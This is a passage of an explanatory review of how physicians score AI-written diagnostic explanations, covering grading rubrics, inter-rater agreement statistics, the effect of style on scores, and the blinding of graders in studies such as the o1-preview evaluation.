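# How fluency, length and authorship affect physicians' ratings of AI diagnostic explanations

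## What are physicians scoring when they grade an AI's diagnostic explanation?

Large language models, the kind of AI behind ChatGPT, can read a description of a patient, name a likely diagnosis and write out the reasons for it. Those written reasons are a *diagnostic explanation*, which some papers call a rationale, whether they come from a model or a physician. To evaluate a model's explanations, researchers usually ask physicians to grade them on a points scale, then compare the scores with those for explanations written by physicians. In several studies since 2024, the models have scored as well as physicians or better.

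OpenAI's o1-preview model, released in September 2024, outscored physicians by one of the widest margins. In *Superhuman performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks* (Brodeur, Buckley and colleagues, 2024), two physicians graded 80 of the model's answers on R-IDEA, a 10-point scale for how well a text documents clinical reasoning. The model earned full marks on 78 of them. On the same cases, attending physicians (fully trained specialists) had earned full marks on 28 of 80 answers, and residents (physicians still in specialty training) on 16 of 72. *Science* published the study in April 2026 as *Performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks of a physician*.

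Whether this result is about reasoning depends on the scale's scoring criteria and on what else in the text can influence the physician's score.

### From case to score

The physicians' scores came from an earlier study, which Mitchell (2024), in *Chatbot Outperformed Physicians in Clinical Reasoning in Head-To-Head Study*, describes. Its authors recruited 21 attendings and 18 residents, and each worked through one of 20 cases from NEJM Healer, a set of virtual patients for teaching clinical reasoning. A case arrives in four stages: the complaint and vital signs, then a fuller history, then the physical examination, then test results. After each stage the physician wrote out and justified a *differential diagnosis*, the ranked list of conditions that could explain the findings. (Brodeur and colleagues' preprint prints the residents' result as 16 of 80, but 18 residents with four answers each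 make 72, and the preprint's plot of 312 scores has room for no more.)

Brodeur and colleagues gave o1-preview the same 20 cases, stage by stage. Their prompt asked for a summary of the problem, a prioritised differential and a justification, which are nearly the same things R-IDEA gives points for. Two attending internists scored each answer separately, and a third settled their differences. The researchers then compared how often each group scored a perfect 10.

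Counting only perfect scores exaggerates the gap. Mitchell reports a median score of 9 out of 10 for attendings, one point below the maximum, and 8 for residents.

Other studies follow roughly the same procedure, in which graders score written answers to cases, but they differ in who grades what. In a trial of 50 physicians, *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024) mixed answers from the model GPT-4 with the human ones and hid from the graders who had written each, a practice called *blinding*. Two graders scored each case and met to seek a consensus when their scores differed by more than 10% of the final score. The physicians worked under time pressure, and those without GPT-4 spent a median of 565 seconds (about nine minutes) on a case, including reading. Graders saw these hurried explanations alongside text from a model that was under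 no such pressure.

### What earns a point

Schaye, Miller and colleagues (2021), in *Development of a Clinical Reasoning Documentation Assessment Tool*, built R-IDEA to give trainees feedback on their hospital admission notes. It has four domains:

- **Interpretive summary, 0 to 4.** One point each for key risk factors, the chief complaint, the time course of the illness, and clinical vocabulary such as "monoarticular" or "volume overload".
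- **Differential diagnosis, 0 to 2.** Full marks if the writer states the differential and ranks it explicitly.
- **Explanation of the leading diagnosis, 0 to 2.** One point for one objective finding, two for two or more.
- **Explanation of alternatives, 0 to 2.** The same rule, and one explained alternative is enough.

A total of 6 or more counts as high quality. Graders mostly check whether an element is present. The developers had only the notes, not the full charts, so they looked for a demonstration of reasoning and were "not reviewing for accuracy", although they expected a supervising physician to judge both in practice. A low score doesn't necessarily mean weak thinking. Across 252 trainee notes, the average score for explaining alternative diagnoses was 0.49 out of 2, which Schaye and colleagues attributed to trainees spending less time on that part rather than lacking a separate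 skill.

In *Large Language Model–Based Assessment of Clinical Reasoning Documentation*, a later project with the same lead author, Schaye, DiTullio and colleagues (2025) wrote a program that scored the differential diagnosis with a simple rule. A note with fewer than two named diagnoses got 0, a note with two diagnoses and words that ranked them got 2, and everything else got 1. Compared with human raters, the program had F1 values of 0.71 to 0.83 (F1 combines false alarms and misses into one figure, and 1 is perfect). So a rule that uses only surface features of the text, with no medical judgement, reproduces much of physicians' scoring in that domain. The team also tried to predict scores in the explanation domains from tagged findings and linking words, but got poor results and gave up, which suggests that graders there respond to more than the number of findings.

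The *Bond score* comes from *Differential Diagnosis Generators* (2012), in which Bond, Schwartz and colleagues tested diagnostic software on 20 cases and gave the top mark of 5 when the exact diagnosis appeared in the program's output. The scale now runs from 0, for a list with nothing close to the correct diagnosis, to 5. *Scaling Clinical Judgment to Evaluate Medical AI* (2026) lists its values as 0, 2, 3, 4 and 5, with no 1. The score depends only on which diagnoses are listed, so the writer's reasons don't affect it, and a correct diagnosis far down the list gets the same score as one at the top. For example, o1-preview received a 5 on a case of *Erysipelothrix* infection even though it ranked the right answer third and called anthrax of the skin the most likely diagnosis. Over 143 published cases, o1-preview had the correct diagnosis somewhere on its list 78.3% of the time and in first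 place 52% of the time.

The Bond score also relies on hindsight, since the grader compares the list with a diagnosis confirmed later. A physician can reason well from the evidence at hand and still be wrong. *A Proposed Rubric for Evaluating Expressed Clinical Reasoning* (2026) would have graders score a differential from 1 to 5 based on what was knowable at that point in the case. A defensible ranking would not lose points just because another condition turned out to be the cause.

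Goh and colleagues used a 19-point *additive rubric*, a scoring list that gives points for each expected item and takes none away for wrong or needless ones. Writers propose three diagnoses, earning one point for each plausible one. They list findings for and against each diagnosis, and each of these six entries earns 0 to 2 points for correctness. The final diagnosis is worth up to 2 points, and so are the next steps. Twelve of the 19 points therefore depend on matching findings to diagnoses, and only two on the final answer. A wrong diagnosis earns no point, but the graders did not penalise sound reasoning that started from one. Of the instruments discussed here, this one comes closest to checking an argument against a case, because the grader has to decide whether each finding counts for or against a diagnosis. However, it has no item for how the writer weighed the findings together. The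 Substack author allenlimd, in *Enumeration Versus Reasoning in Large Language Model AI Clinical Benchmarks*, objects that a similar 22-item rubric for treatment decisions rewards listing.

The last method is the plain rating, often called a Likert scale. Graders pick a number against a short description, so the wording of the description matters a lot. *Performance evaluation of large language models*, a study of emergency diagnoses, uses a five-point scale for how comprehensive a differential is. *AI Consilium* (2026) uses a scale of 0 to 3. An answer scores 0 if it contains fabricated information that invalidates the conclusion, a penalty that additive rubrics lack. But to score 3 it must be "clinically convincing", so a good answer is defined partly by whether it persuades the grader.

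### The study in *Science*

R-IDEA was the instrument in only one of Brodeur and colleagues' six experiments. The others used different cases, different scales and different humans.

| Experiment | Cases | Scoring | Human comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published case conferences | 143 from the *New England Journal of Medicine* | Two physicians: Bond score, plus 0 to 2 for the proposed tests | None; earlier results from GPT-4 and diagnostic software |
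| NEJM Healer | 20 teaching cases in four stages | Two physicians: R-IDEA | Attendings and residents from the earlier study |
| Grey Matters | 5 cases about treatment and next steps | Two physicians: an additive rubric for each case | 375 answers from an earlier trial, 176 of them written with GPT-4's help |
| Landmark | 6 cases that nobody has publicly released | Two physicians: the 19-point rubric | The 50 physicians in Goh and colleagues' trial |
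| Probability estimates | 5 primary-care cases | No graders; distance from reference probabilities | 553 practitioners from an earlier survey |
| Emergency department | 79 real patients at three points in their stay | Two blinded physicians: Bond score | Two attendings who wrote differentials for this study |

Four physicians, working in two pairs, did the main grading, and all four co-authored the study. The Grey Matters comparison comes from *GPT-4 assistance for improvement of physician performance on patient care tasks*, a randomised trial with 92 practising physicians. On the Grey Matters cases, o1-preview's median score was 86%, compared with 34% for physicians with conventional resources. On the Landmark cases, the medians were 97% and 74% respectively, but the model had written only six answers, and the 95% confidence interval for the gap ran from −0.4 to 40.9 percentage points.

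Brodeur and colleagues collected new human answers only for the emergency experiment, which is also the only one for which they report blinding their graders. It used o1, the successor to o1-preview. To hide who had written each answer, they used software to extract the diagnoses, spell out abbreviations and cut the list to five items. This removed the prose, so the study's fairest comparison between model and physician is between lists of diagnoses, with no explanations to grade. In the published results for 76 patients, as reported by the clinical reference service epocrates, o1 gave the exact or a very close diagnosis at first assessment in 67.1% of cases, compared with 50.0% and 55.3% for the two attendings. Gustavo Carneiro of the University of Surrey, in the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to study evaluating performance of a large language model*, stressed that the task was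 to write a second opinion, not to make decisions in real time.

Only the R-IDEA, Grey Matters and Landmark results remain as evidence on written reasoning. In all three, the physicians' answers and scores came from earlier work.

### Four properties of an explanation

An invented case helps to separate the things a grader might be responding to. A 61-year-old man with long-standing high blood pressure has had severe chest pain for two hours. It began suddenly, at full force, and has moved through to his back. His blood pressure is 172/94 in the right arm and 138/80 in the left. His neurological examination is normal, and so are his electrocardiogram and a first troponin, a blood marker of heart damage. He has an aortic dissection, a tear in the wall of the body's main artery. One writer offers this:

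> This 61-year-old man with long-standing hypertension has had two hours of acute, severe chest pain, most consistent with acute coronary syndrome. His age and vascular risk support this diagnosis, and a normal initial electrocardiogram and troponin do not exclude it this early. Aortic dissection is worth considering but is less likely because his arm pressures are symmetrical and his neurological examination is normal.

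Another writes:

> Aortic dissection. Sudden pain through to the back, 34-point gap between arm pressures. CT angiogram now. Heart attack less likely.

The first text is *fluent*: it reads easily, in an organised and professional tone. Fluency describes only the prose, so a fluent text can still give the wrong diagnosis. The text may well also be *persuasive*, meaning that it leads readers to accept its conclusion. Persuasion depends on the reader as much as on the text, and a vascular surgeon would probably find the second version more convincing.

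An explanation is *sound* if its findings are true of the case and support its conclusion. The terse version is sound, but the polished version fails on both counts. It says the arm pressures are symmetrical when they are not, and it omits the pain's sudden onset and spread to the back, the two features of the pain that point most clearly to the aorta.

The wrong answer scores higher than the right one on R-IDEA. A grader who accepted its findings without checking them could give it all 10 points: four for the summary, two for an explicit ranking, and two each for explaining the leading diagnosis and the alternative. A grader who checked the arm pressures might take off one point. The right answer gets about 6 because it leaves out the risk factors and gives no reason for doubting a heart attack. Both answers would get a Bond score of 5 because both lists include aortic dissection.

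The fourth property is *faithfulness*, which is whether the explanation reports what actually led its author to the answer. An explanation can be sound without being faithful. For example, a model that had met this very case in its training data could recall the diagnosis and still cite the arm pressures. Brodeur and colleagues looked for signs of such recall by splitting the published case conferences at October 2023, when o1-preview's training data ended. The model was right in 79.8% of the earlier cases and 73.5% of the later ones, a difference well within chance (p = 0.59). This is some reassurance about the overall accuracy figure, but it doesn't show how the model reached any single answer. A physician with the case and the text can check soundness, given time and knowledge. Checking faithfulness requires experiments on the model itself, such as changing the arm pressures and seeing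 whether the diagnosis changes. Graders can therefore score only the reasoning an explanation expresses, a limit reflected in the title of *A Proposed Rubric for Evaluating Expressed Clinical Reasoning*.

### A simple model of a score

These distinctions fit into a rough equation for the number that a grader writes down:

*score = soundness + style + grader leniency + error*

Style is the effect of a text's length, order, tone and vocabulary on its score. Leniency is a grader's tendency to score high or low regardless of the text. Error is everything else, such as the effect of a grader missing a finding late in the afternoon. When a study compares the average score of a model's explanations with that of a group of physicians' explanations, the difference is the sum of the differences in all four terms.

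Study design can deal with two of those terms fairly easily. If the same graders mark both sets of answers, their leniency cancels out, and using more cases and more graders reduces the error. Neither step removes the effect of style, because graders who trained in the same profession may well share a taste in prose, and averaging their scores doesn't remove a taste they share.

Style and score can be linked without bias. People who think clearly often write clearly, so polished explanations would tend to score higher even if graders were indifferent to polish. Style biases a score only if it changes the score when soundness stays the same. The two chest-pain explanations can't show whether this happens, because they differ in both style and soundness. A proper test needs two versions of one explanation, with the same findings and inference but different prose.

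The equation is a simplification. Its terms may interact. For example, polish could count for more when the disease is rare and the grader cannot easily check the claims. Some style is also scored deliberately, as with R-IDEA's point for clinical vocabulary. The scale also stops at 10, so when a model scores 10 on 78 of 80 answers, the scores cannot show differences in soundness or style among those 78.

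The gap between 78 perfect scores and 28 could still reflect differences in the answers' soundness, their style or the graders' leniency. Evelyn Bin Ling and Priyank Jain graded o1-preview's answers, while the physicians' scores came from the earlier study, and neither Ling nor Jain was an author of that study. R-IDEA's fixed descriptions leave less room for a generous or strict grader than a bare 1-to-5 rating would. But the median attending scored 9 out of 10, and a grader who habitually withheld one point would turn a large share of perfect scores into 9s.

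## How far do physicians agree when they grade the same explanation?

A habit of withholding one point would matter less if physicians usually gave the same text the same score. Researchers test this by having two or more physicians grade the same texts independently and reporting how far they agree. Different measures of agreement can give very different impressions. In the published version of the o1-preview study (Brodeur, Buckley and colleagues, 2026), two graders gave the same score 87% of the time on one task and 54% of the time on another, yet the standard agreement statistic was higher for the second task.

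### Correcting for chance

Percentage agreement is the share of texts to which two graders give the same score. It is easy to read, but luck inflates it. Two graders who each handed out full marks at random to 90% of texts would still agree on 82% of them (0.9 × 0.9 for full marks, plus 0.1 × 0.1 for less). *Kappa* subtracts the luck:

*kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)*

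Kappa estimates chance agreement from how often each grader uses each score. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, 0 means agreement no better than chance, and a negative value means agreement worse than chance. Researchers conventionally call values of 0.41 to 0.60 moderate agreement and 0.61 to 0.80 substantial agreement.

When nearly all the scores are the same, kappa can be low even if physicians agree on most explanations. Suppose two physicians read 100 explanations and decide only whether each deserves full marks. In every row of this table, they disagree about 10 explanations, and each physician is stricter on five of them.

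| Both give full marks | Neither does | Only one does | Observed agreement | Chance agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 45 | 45 | 10 | 90% | 50% | 0.80 |
| 85 | 5 | 10 | 90% | 82% | 0.44 |
| 90 | 0 | 10 | 90% | 90.5% | −0.05 |

All three pairs agree 90% of the time, but kappa drops from 0.80 to just below zero. In the last row, each physician marked down five explanations, and never the same one, so their scores contain no evidence that either can recognise a weak explanation.

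Some other statistics, such as Gwet's AC1, stay high in this situation. AC1 estimates chance agreement differently and comes to 0.89 for the last row. *Classifying American Society of Anesthesiologists Physical Status* (Chen, Ruan and colleagues, 2026) reports both AC1 and kappa for two anesthesiologists who checked 40 rationales that a version of Meta's Llama 3 had written for patients' preoperative risk classes. The two gave the same verdict at least 87.5% of the time, with kappa between 0.22 and 0.44 and AC1 between 0.85 and 0.87. Chen and colleagues correctly attribute the gap to the large share of top ratings, but the higher figure doesn't show that the graders could tell a flawed rationale from a sound one. Two graders who gave every text full marks without reading it would have an AC1 of 1 and an undefined kappa, because the kappa formula would divide zero by zero.

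On a scale with many points, plain kappa counts ratings of 9 and 10 as disagreeing just as much as ratings of 2 and 10. A *weighted kappa* gives partial credit when ratings are close and usually comes out higher, so the two aren't directly comparable.

### The graders of o1-preview

Brodeur and colleagues report a kappa for every task that physicians graded. Two physicians scored each one.

| What they graded | Texts | Same score | Kappa |
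|---|---|---|---|
| NEJM Healer answers, on R-IDEA | 80 | 79 (99%) | 0.89 |
| Grey Matters answers, on a rubric for each case | 15 | – | 0.71 |
| Differentials for published case conferences, Bond score | 143 | 120 (84%) | 0.66 |
| Differentials for emergency patients, Bond score | 911 | 496 (54%) | 0.51 |
| Landmark answers, on the 19-point rubric | 6 | – | 0.42 |
| Proposed tests for published case conferences | 130 | 113 (87%) | 0.26 |

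The figure for the proposed tests is low for the same reason as in the invented example. The graders rated most of the plans "exactly right", so chance agreement was high. Solving the formula for it gives about 82%. Brodeur and colleagues give the same explanation for the low figure.

The published R-IDEA kappa of 0.89 is high, but it has a similar weakness. It depends on a handful of answers, because 78 of the 80 final scores were perfect. If one grader had marked down answers A and B, and the other A, B and C, they would have agreed on 79 of 80, and a kappa based only on whether each answer got full marks would be 0.79. If the second grader had instead given B full marks, they would still have agreed on 78 of 80, but that one change would have lowered the kappa to 0.49, from "substantial" to "moderate" agreement. The published kappa is higher than 0.79, perhaps because it counts close scores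 on the 10-point scale as partial agreement. It also doesn't show whether these two graders would have agreed with the people who scored the attendings and residents.

The emergency figure has a much firmer basis, because the two graders scored 911 lists of diagnoses, of varying quality, from o1, GPT-4o and two attendings. They gave different scores to 415 of them. Even 0.51 is a generous summary of their agreement. It must be a weighted kappa, which gives partial credit for close scores, because a plain kappa could not get that high with 54% agreement and five possible scores. The disagreement doesn't undermine o1's lead over the attendings. The same blinded pair scored everyone's lists, so their random errors would blur the differences between them rather than favour one.

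The Landmark kappa comes from only six answers, nearly all of which scored close to the maximum. Using the same rubric, Goh and colleagues reported a weighted kappa of 0.66 among three graders, on answers whose scores varied far more. Six answers are too few to conclude much from the difference, but agreement statistics tend to fall when the texts are similar in quality. The gap was smaller for the Grey Matters cases, with a kappa of 0.71 here and 0.80 in the original trial.

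### How much one rating is worth

Kappa works best with two graders and a few categories. For points scales and larger panels, researchers often report an *intraclass correlation coefficient* (ICC), the share of the variation in scores that comes from the texts. Let *T* be the variance from differences between the texts, and *N* the variance from the graders' leniency and error. For a single rating:

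*ICC = T / (T + N)*

If the graders err independently, averaging *k* of them leaves *T* unchanged and divides *N* by *k*. The ICC of the average is therefore *T / (T + N/k)*. Now call the single-rating ICC *r*, so that *T* and *N* make up shares *r* and 1 − *r* of the total. Substituting these gives the Spearman-Brown formula:

*ICC of the average = k × r / (1 + (k − 1) × r)*

Kremer, Knitza and colleagues (2026) report both kinds of ICC in *A patient-derived benchmark for evaluating large language models in connective tissue diseases*. Five rheumatologists who had no training for the task rated AI answers to 80 questions from patient organisations for lupus and three related diseases. The answers were meant for patients and were not diagnostic explanations. They came from ChatGPT-5, Claude 4.0 Sonnet, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Google's AI Overview in late summer and autumn 2025.

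The intraclass correlation coefficient (ICC) for a single rating was 0.109, so only about a ninth of the variation in one rheumatologist's ratings came from differences between the answers. The published ICC for the average of five ratings was 0.379, which matches the Spearman-Brown prediction. By the same formula, the study would have needed 33 rheumatologists to reach an ICC of 0.8.

Agreement was low partly because the answers differed little in quality. On a scale where 1 is excellent and 5 is inadequate, the average ratings for medical correctness were all between 1.23 and 1.98. *T* was probably small, so even modest differences between raters would be large by comparison. The patients who rated the same answers had single-rating ICCs of 0.068 to 0.204, about as low as the specialists'. The rheumatologists still had a clear overall preference, ranking Gemini's answer first 63% of the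 time and Google's last 57% of the time. Noisy ratings can produce a stable ranking of systems when there are hundreds of ratings, but they don't reliably measure the quality of any one answer.

Some studies report the ICC for a single rater, and others report it for the average of several raters. In *Evaluating Chain-of-Thought reasoning in large language models for thyroid ultrasound interpretation*, Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2026) had three radiologists rate 240 pieces of model reasoning for clinical plausibility. Their ICC of 0.634, which they call good, is for the average of the three. The Spearman-Brown formula converts this to about 0.37 for one radiologist, which is still well above 0.109 but closer to it than 0.634 is. The estimate is also imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval for the average from 0.330 to 0.810.

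### What raises and lowers agreement

Three larger studies help show what affects these figures. In *Evaluating Large Language Model Raters for German Open-Response Clinical Questions* (Philipp, Fassbender and colleagues, 2026), ten physicians marked short factual answers from five models as correct or incorrect, with a reference answer on the screen. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) analyses 60,896 judgments from HealthBench, an OpenAI benchmark in which physicians decide whether a chatbot's reply meets a stated criterion. In *Large Language Model–Assisted Radiology Report Quality Assurance* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), three radiologists rated the explanations that the model Qwen3 gave for errors it had found in radiology reports.

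| Study | What physicians judged | Graders | Texts or cases | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | Explanations of errors in radiology reports | 3 | 300 | ICC above 0.89 |
| Goh and colleagues | Diagnostic reasoning, 19-point rubric | 3 | Answers to 6 cases | Weighted kappa 0.66 |
| Philipp and colleagues | Correctness of short answers | 10 | 1,000 | Kappa 0.61 |
| Zhang and colleagues | Plausibility of reasoning about thyroid scans | 3 | 240 | ICC 0.63 for the average, about 0.37 for one |
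| Borgohain and Mariathas | Whether replies met set criteria | 186, mostly two per case | 29,511 | Same verdict in 77.5% of cases |
| Chen and colleagues | Rationales for surgical risk classes | 2 | 40 | Kappa 0.22 to 0.44 |
| Kremer and colleagues | Answers to patients' questions | 5 | 312 | ICC 0.38 for the average, 0.11 for one |

Chance could account for much of the agreement in the HealthBench figure. Physicians judged that the reply met the criterion 77% of the time, and two graders guessing at that rate would agree in about 65% of cases. Correcting for chance gives a kappa a little under 0.4. HealthBench's developers report a different figure for agreement between physicians, 55% to 75%, probably because they used macro-F1, which weights met and unmet criteria equally. For another benchmark, MedHELM, Borgohain and Mariathas quote an ICC of 0.43 between clinicians who used rating scales.

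Graders agree more when they have something definite to check. In Philipp and colleagues' study, ten physicians graded correctness and also rated how difficult each question was, a much looser judgement. Their Krippendorff's alpha, a relative of kappa that can handle many graders at once, was 0.598 for correctness and 0.208 for difficulty. *RubricsTree* (2026) reports that replacing an automated grader's overall scores, which were based on general principles, with specific yes-or-no criteria raised its ICC with a panel of six experts from 0.291 to 0.876, and its kappa from 0.431 to 0.787. This was agreement between software and physicians, so agreement between two physicians may not improve as much.

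The wording of criteria seems to affect agreement less when they are all yes-or-no questions. In HealthBench, physicians disagreed more on criteria that required a value judgement than on factual ones, but this and other surface features of the criteria explained only about 1% of the disagreement.

**Missing information.** HealthBench physicians disagreed in 28.0% of cases when the conversation was ambiguous or left out something they needed to know. When the information was complete but the medicine itself was uncertain, they disagreed in 13.4%, almost the same as when there was no uncertainty (13.2%). Studies of diagnosis usually give graders a complete case, so this is mildly encouraging, but the explanation itself can still have gaps. *ClinConsensus* (2026), a Chinese benchmark, compares two independent groups of physicians on 5,750 model replies. Disagreement often arose over replies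 that were broadly plausible but left a decision point, a drug restriction or the threshold for emergency care implicit. One grader may read the missing step into the text while another marks it as absent.

**Lenient and strict graders.** Differences in leniency accounted for 2.4% of the variance in HealthBench judgments, and leaving out the votes of the seven most unusual physicians lowered the disagreement rate by only 0.06 percentage points. Another 81.8% of the variance includes real differences between replies on which the physicians agreed, because Borgohain and Mariathas's statistical model has no term for the quality of the reply. They therefore go too far in treating that share as noise in how physicians respond to particular cases. The small figure for leniency is more reliable, and makes it less likely that strict graders alone explain the attendings' lower R-IDEA scores. But HealthBench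 asks yes-or-no questions, and R-IDEA's 10-point total leaves more room for a strict grader to differ from a generous one.

The three radiologists in Zhang and colleagues' study had 1, 5 and 10 years of experience. Their ratings differed significantly for only one of the four models, xAI's Grok-3. The junior radiologist gave its reasoning a median of 5.0 out of 5, the middle one 3.5 and the senior one 4.0. Grok-3 also wrote the longest explanations, so the amount of detail may have impressed the less experienced reader more. With one radiologist at each level, though, the difference could equally reflect personal taste.

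Blankson (2026), in *Assessment of Physician Preferences for Large Language Model–Generated Responses Across Geographic Regions*, asked 52 physicians to rank anonymous answers to medical questions from Reddit. Each question had one answer from a verified physician and two from AI models. Physicians at every level of experience ranked the human answers last on average, which suggests that experience doesn't remove the preference for AI answers. Among the nine with more than 15 years in practice, the average rank was 1.75 for AI answers and 2.62 for physicians' answers, where 1 is best. These were again answers for patients, and the survey did not measure how far the physicians agreed with one another.

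If a physician's own ratings of the same text change from month to month, they can't be expected to match a colleague's. Wang and colleagues had their three radiologists rate 90 of the explanations again after about four months, in a new order. All the ICCs, both between radiologists and for each radiologist over time, were above 0.89. Agreement was probably high partly because Qwen3's explanations concerned errors visible in the report itself, such as a fracture on the right that the conclusion placed on the left. A radiologist could check them by rereading a few lines. Harder judgements can be much less stable. Borgohain and Mariathas cite a study in which pathologists looked at the same breast biopsies twice and, for those with atypia, a borderline finding, repeated their own diagnosis only 53% of the time. Nobody has run a comparable test on the HealthBench physicians.

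Agreement figures also depend on which judgements the researchers count. Philipp and colleagues let physicians decline to judge answers outside their expertise and left those cases out of the kappa. The median physician declined 2.7% of the time on the easiest questions and 13.7% on the hardest. A study that required every grader to give a score would include guesses. The figures also depend on whether a physician is compared with one colleague or with the majority. Pairs of physicians among the ten had an average kappa of 0.61, while a single physician had a kappa of 0.71 with the majority view of the other nine. Google's Gemini 3 Flash reached 0.69 against the majority, which is close to the single physician's 0.71. It would be misleading to compare that score with the 0.61 for pairs and conclude that the AI grader did better than physicians.

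### Why agreement is not validity

Poor agreement limits how well a score can measure quality. Under the usual assumptions of test theory, the correlation between a rating and the quality it is meant to measure can't exceed the square root of the rating's ICC. In the connective tissue study, that limit is 0.33 for one rheumatologist's rating and 0.62 for the average of all five.

Graders who agree may still be measuring the wrong thing. Two physicians who both failed to check the arm pressures in the polished chest-pain explanation could agree perfectly by giving it full marks.

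The ICC can't detect this because *T* covers every difference between texts that graders respond to consistently, including differences in style. Suppose that soundness and style vary independently, and that soundness contributes 2 units of variance, style that all the graders like contributes 4, and leniency and error together contribute 2. The ICC is then (2 + 4) / 8 = 0.75, which would count as good in most papers, but soundness accounts for only a quarter of the variance. Averaging five graders' ratings raises the ICC to 0.94 and soundness's share to 31%, but adding more graders could never raise that share above a third.

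In *Explainable neuro-symbolic artificial intelligence for automated interpretation of corneal topography*, Wang and Qin (2026) report high agreement that shows little about the ratings' validity. Two corneal specialists rated 20 reports that DeepSeek and GPT-5.3 had written to explain a diagnosis from eye measurements. The average scores were 4.7 to 4.8 out of 5, with a kappa of 0.92. But the same two specialists had set the reference diagnoses, so any mistake or preference they shared could have affected both those diagnoses and the ratings. It is also unclear what the kappa measures. Wang and Qin attach it to the report ratings in their results but describe it as agreement on the diagnoses in their discussion.

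Many studies also settle disagreements before they analyse the scores. Graders in Goh and colleagues' trial did this by discussion, while a third physician decided disputed R-IDEA scores for o1-preview. Discussion can correct a mistake, such as a finding that one grader missed, but it can also let the more senior or more confident grader prevail. Either way, only one score remains in the data, so a 15 that both graders gave at first looks the same as a compromise between 12 and 18. Measuring agreement before the discussion preserves some of that information. Agreement measured afterwards would be close to perfect whatever the graders had first thought, and their errors would no longer be independent, which the Spearman-Brown formula requires them to be.

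Philipp and colleagues resolved disagreements with extra votes and allowed no discussion. For most of their questions, two physicians marked each answer, and 2,770 of 18,000 answers had no majority at first. Another physician's vote settled 2,537 of these (92%). That high rate is little evidence of who was right, because with only two possible verdicts, any third vote breaks a tie, even one cast at random.

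## Can blinded physicians tell AI explanations from physicians' own?

Blinding works only if the text doesn't reveal its author. A grader who has noticed that the AI often uses bold headings and gives long answers will soon recognise its work even with the name removed. Some researchers check for this by asking graders to guess who wrote each text.

Physicians' ability to tell the two apart varies widely between studies. In the emergency-department part of the o1-preview study, Brodeur and colleagues asked two physicians to guess whether bare lists of diagnoses came from a physician or an AI, and both usually answered "can't tell". In *Advancing Medical Artificial Intelligence Using a Century of Cases* (Buckley, Conci and colleagues, 2025), five internists read full written discussions of cases, half by invited experts and half by an AI system, and named the right author only 26% of the time.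 *Comparative Evaluation of a Medical Large Language Model* (Dennstädt, Schmerder and colleagues, 2025) reports that radiation oncologists did much better with short answers to clinical questions, recognising 78% of the experts' answers and 72% of the model's. Much of this variation probably comes from how hard the researchers had worked to make the writing styles match.

### Scoring the guesses

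The percentage of right guesses is hard to interpret when graders can also answer "can't tell". Clinical trials have the same problem when they ask patients whether they received the drug or the placebo. One solution is a *blinding index*:

*blinding index = (right guesses − wrong guesses) / all answers, including "can't tell"*

The index is 1 if every answer is right, −1 if every answer is wrong, and 0 if right and wrong answers are equally common. This is the simplest form of a measure by Bang and colleagues, which *A New Framework for Interpreting the Outcomes* explains. Trialists calculate it separately for the treatment and control groups. Here the groups are texts by AI and by physicians.

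Calculating the index separately for physicians' and the model's answers matters in the radiation oncology study because three out of four answers came from physicians. A reader who called every answer human would have been right 75% of the time, even if they couldn't tell the two apart. That reader's index would be 1 for the physicians' answers and −1 for the model's, which average to 0.

| Study | Texts judged | Right | Wrong | Can't tell | Index |
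|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brodeur and colleagues, Grader A | 912 lists of diagnoses | 139 | 11 | 762 | 0.14 |
| Brodeur and colleagues, Grader B | 912 lists of diagnoses | 28 | 23 | 861 | 0.01 |
| Buckley and colleagues | 62 case discussions | 16 | 44 | 2 | −0.45 |
| Dennstädt and colleagues, experts' answers | 150 short answers | 117 | 33 | – | 0.56 |
| Dennstädt and colleagues, model's answers | 50 short answers | 36 | 14 | – | 0.44 |

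A review of acupuncture trials, *Does different information disclosure on placebo control affect blinding and trial outcomes?*, treats values between −0.2 and 0.2 as random guessing, values of 0.2 and above as unblinded, and values of −0.2 and below as "opposite guess". These cut-offs are conventions, and some trialists accept values up to 0.30.

### How to read "can't tell"

Brodeur and colleagues conclude that "blinding was successful". Grader A named the right author 15.2% of the time and answered "can't tell" 83.6% of the time. For Grader B, the figures were 3.1% and 94.4%.

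Grader A's accuracy of 15.2% may be low mainly because A rarely guessed. If both of A's percentages are shares of all the lists, A guessed on only 16.4% of them and was right in about 93% of those guesses (15.2 / 16.4).

The article's main text doesn't give the denominators and leaves the details to a supplementary table, but the published percentages are enough to test the assumption. Four sources (o1, GPT-4o and two attendings) each produced lists for 76 patients at three stages, which makes 912 lists. The counts in the table above are the whole numbers that reproduce all four percentages as shares of 912. The 3.1% can't be the share of B's actual guesses that were right, because B made 51 guesses, so one right guess would be 2.0% and two would be 3.9%.

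Grader A could therefore recognise some of the authors. Half of the lists came from models, so coin-tossing would have given about 75 right answers in 150 guesses, far fewer than 139. B's 28 out of 51 is about what a coin would produce. (The preprint gave B's "can't tell" share as 84.6%, which would imply about 120 wrong guesses and only 26 right ones. That was probably a misprint for 94.6%.)

Brodeur and colleagues had developed their clean-up procedure because people and models structure a differential differently, so it is surprising that there was anything left for Grader A to recognise. In their preprint, they report that an emergency physician on the team compared 100 cleaned lists with the originals and found the same meaning in 99. The software had turned the other one into a list of follow-up tests. But the choice of diagnoses can itself be a clue. For example, five rare and very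 specific diseases might suggest a model, and two common ones might suggest a busy attending. Brodeur and colleagues don't say in the article what Grader A noticed.

It is fair to call the blinding "successful" in a limited sense. A declined to name an author for about five lists in six, and B for about 19 in 20, so neither could have used knowledge of the author to favour one side on most lists. Both indices also fall within the range for random guessing.

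However, "can't tell" doesn't always mean the grader has no idea. *A New Framework for Interpreting the Outcomes* describes the concern that people choose it out of caution, to appear balanced. The wording of the question matters too. *A simple blinding index for randomized controlled trials* (2024) compares two trials in which 60% and 99% of patients answered "I don't know", although it considers the blinding equally good in both. It recommends not offering that answer. Both emergency graders were also co-authors and knew which result would count as good blinding, which is another reason to prefer a forced choice.

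If A had been forced to guess on the remaining 762 lists and had performed at chance, A's overall accuracy would have been 57%. Accuracy could have been higher if A had unreported hunches about some of those lists.

Since the graders saw no prose, the test also reveals little about whether physicians can recognise an AI's explanations.

### When the guesses are consistently wrong

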